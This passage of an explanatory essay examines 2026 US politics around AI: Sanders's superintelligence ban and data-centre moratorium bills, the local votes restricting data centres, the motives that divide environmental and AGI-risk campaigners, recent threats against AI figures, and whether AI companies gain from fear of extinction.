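The House version went to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee and the Senate version to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. Neither had become law by early December, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the next Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*.

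Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, will have more allies. The party won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Landes. Days after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". A committee chair who supported the bill could at least hold hearings and a vote.

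Passing it would be much harder. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to pass the Senate, and a president's veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override it. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, though he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. Many Democrats also want something milder than a permanent ban. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for mandatory safeguards and testing, and wanted to "pump the brakes" until they were in place.

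In a speech in December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only a president can legally do this, so the declaration had no force. Its purpose was political, and Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, describes Sanders as building a strategy around human survival and a ban on superintelligence.

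The midterm results are weak evidence of support for the bill, because superintelligence was not on the ballot. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so voters concerned only about their electricity bills would have answered yes. It also didn't distinguish supporters from opponents.

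### The votes against data centres

The clearest votes against the AI industry were local. Voters in ten states decided on measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI. The tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot counted 45. By the next morning, 33 restrictions had passed, six more were ahead and five places had reported no results.

Only in Harwood, North Dakota, had the vote favoured the industry. Voters there rejected a rule that would have made the local government hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, but they did not approve a data centre.

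Sanders prefers to say that 46 of 47 communities voted for limits. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports a matching count by the website Ballotpedia, which found at least 50 measures on ballots in 2026, 47 of which had a result by 4 November. Other outlets counted about 40, probably because they included different measures. The overall result is the same whichever count is right.

The restrictions varied a lot. Urbana and Hubbard, in Ohio, banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 per cent in favour. Four other Ohio cities banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). One place in Kansas banned, for ten years, centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse this (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

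Residents had put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so these were mostly places where people were already angry. But national polls also show strong opposition. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, nearly half of them "strongly" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Common Dreams reports that about 60 per cent supported limits on new data centres in an Associated Press poll in September. Neither figure measures support for a national ban on building them.

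### Why people oppose data centres

Voters worried mostly about data centres' use of electricity, water and land, their effect on bills, and the noise from their cooling systems and generators. Betz also lists local control and the speed of construction (*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

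Some campaigners see opposition to data centres as part of a longer struggle against environmental racism, because companies are more likely to build them in communities of colour. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had spent years fighting pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80 per cent voted for restrictions.

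People can oppose AI for reasons that don't depend on AGI, such as its effects on the environment, work or children. The Associated Press and its partners found that 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Much of the increase came from Democrats. *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*, published by Reader Supported News, reports that Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, co-sponsored a bill to protect minors from chatbots.

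Someone who opposes AGI would still object to a data centre that caused no local problems. If a company built a silent data centre in an empty desert, ran it on its own solar panels and used no local water, many of the people Davis met would no longer object. A member of PauseAI would object just as much as before, and perhaps more if the new centre was bigger.

More efficient chips would divide the two groups in the same way. If engineers halved the electricity each calculation needs, people near a data centre might be pleased, but someone who fears superintelligence would notice that the company could do twice as many calculations for the same money.

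So most data-centre campaigns aren't motivated by opposition to AGI. They could still slow its development, since training a powerful model takes enormous amounts of computing, but so far they seem to have had little effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a total capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring online by 2027.

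A town can ban data centres only within its own boundaries, and developers can often build elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would be legal in the four Ohio cities that set their limit at 25 megawatts. For now, the November votes are better evidence of public anger than of delays to construction, though they may affect later projects more than those already under way.

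### Where the two groups meet

The two groups come closest in a bill that Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This would give opponents of data centres what they want, at least for a while, but the bill's opening findings cite catastrophe as well as jobs. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes Musk on the demon and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Sanders's office also supported the bill by citing the 2023 pause letter, whose signers wanted to stop the training of models but hadn't asked to stop construction.

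A national moratorium on new data centres would be much harder to avoid than a local one, but companies could still build abroad and train better models on the computers they already have. This makes it a rather indirect measure for people who fear superintelligence. Its advantage is that an inspector can see whether a data centre is being built without having to judge whether the software inside is too intelligent.

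The two groups also share a complaint about who gets to decide, which is a version of the argument from consent. Sanders applied it to the future of humanity when he told the Pro-Human Assembly that the public had had "virtually no input" and that a handful of very rich people had made nearly all the decisions. Environmental campaigners apply it to data centres, and want a meaningful say in whether companies build them in their communities at all.

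This complaint appeals to people on the right too. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined the assembly alongside Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the two men had already agreed in opposing data centres. They agree on little else, and a shared dislike of technology companies may not be enough to keep them allied once someone has to write a detailed law.

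Money could also divide the groups. A town might accept a data centre in return for cheaper electricity or a new school, but no such offer would satisfy someone who thinks the computers will help to kill everyone. Trump has tried something like this, getting companies to promise to cover their own energy costs and pay dividends to local communities. These promises came too late to change many votes in November, but a more generous offer might work better next time.

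Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that AI companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Musk alone spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, according to Mother Jones, though not all of this was about AI. Even so, the lopsided results suggest that money did little to win over people voting on data centres.

### Threats and attacks

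De Garis predicted that people would assassinate the heads of companies building artificial brains. Nothing on that scale has happened, but a few incidents since late 2025 have worried both companies and campaigners.

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member in a dispute over money and had renounced non-violence. Its members feared that he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees, so they told the police. He had joined the group because he feared human extinction, but that doesn't establish what he meant to do.

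In April 2026, police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors alleged that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that he was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity that advocated killing the people who run AI companies. If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive. But a criminal complaint is only the prosecutors' account, and it can't establish how much any other troubles contributed.

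That same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The note suggests a local grievance rather than a fear of superintelligence. Violence can therefore come from either group, not only from people who believe that AI will kill everyone.

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence. PauseAI tells its protesters to stay peaceful and obey the law. It condemned the attack on Altman's house and said the suspect had joined its public online forum but had no role in the organisation. Stop AI accepts that its protesters may be arrested for blocking a door.

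Critics argue that campaigners who keep saying a company is about to kill everyone shouldn't be surprised when a listener tries to stop it by force. They are partly right, because a frightened and isolated person may overlook the campaigners' calls for treaties. But it would be odd to keep quiet about a real danger for that reason. Campaigners can reduce the risk of violence by being honest about how uncertain the danger is and by offering angry people lawful ways to act.

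### Whether companies benefit from the fear

Some people suspect that AI companies spread the fear of extinction themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, suggested in 2023 that large companies were spreading this fear because they didn't want to compete with free, open models. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulations that suited it.

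Fear of AGI could benefit a company building it, because a model that might end the world sounds very powerful, which could attract customers and investors. Fear could also lead to strict rules, which a rich company could follow more easily than a small rival. OpenAI could afford a $50 million licence, for example, but the expense would put a start-up with ten employees out of business.

However, the suspicion fits the chief executives much better than it fits everyone else who is worried, since many of the people who give these warnings don't gain from them. Hinton left Google before he spoke freely about the danger, and Bengio is a university professor. Employees who endorse a bill that could dissolve their own company risk their salaries, and the pause would apply to the largest companies first.

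Fear of an indifferent superintelligence may not fully explain the executives' position either. Their statements usually stop short of anything that would cost them much. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries also slowed, and OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety improves. TechRadar contrasts this with Sanders's permanent limit, which would badly damage companies whose value depends on expected breakthroughs. Both a cynical executive and a sincere one who thinks superintelligence can be made safe would oppose a ban and ask for rules that slow down competitors.

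Companies' actions when caution costs them money are better evidence. In September, Sanders's office complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up their promises to pause if AI became unsafe. By December, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay training its next leading model while it strengthened its safety measures, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic could lose customers through a delay, so the delay is harder to dismiss as advertising, although a short delay might also improve the company's reputation.

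Sanders calls the executives oligarchs and argues that nobody should trust them, but he also quotes Musk and Amodei to show that AI is dangerous. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because people are usually more believable when they admit something that could hurt their business. But if some of the warnings are partly advertising, they are weaker evidence than he suggests, and he would do better to rely on scientists who have nothing to sell.
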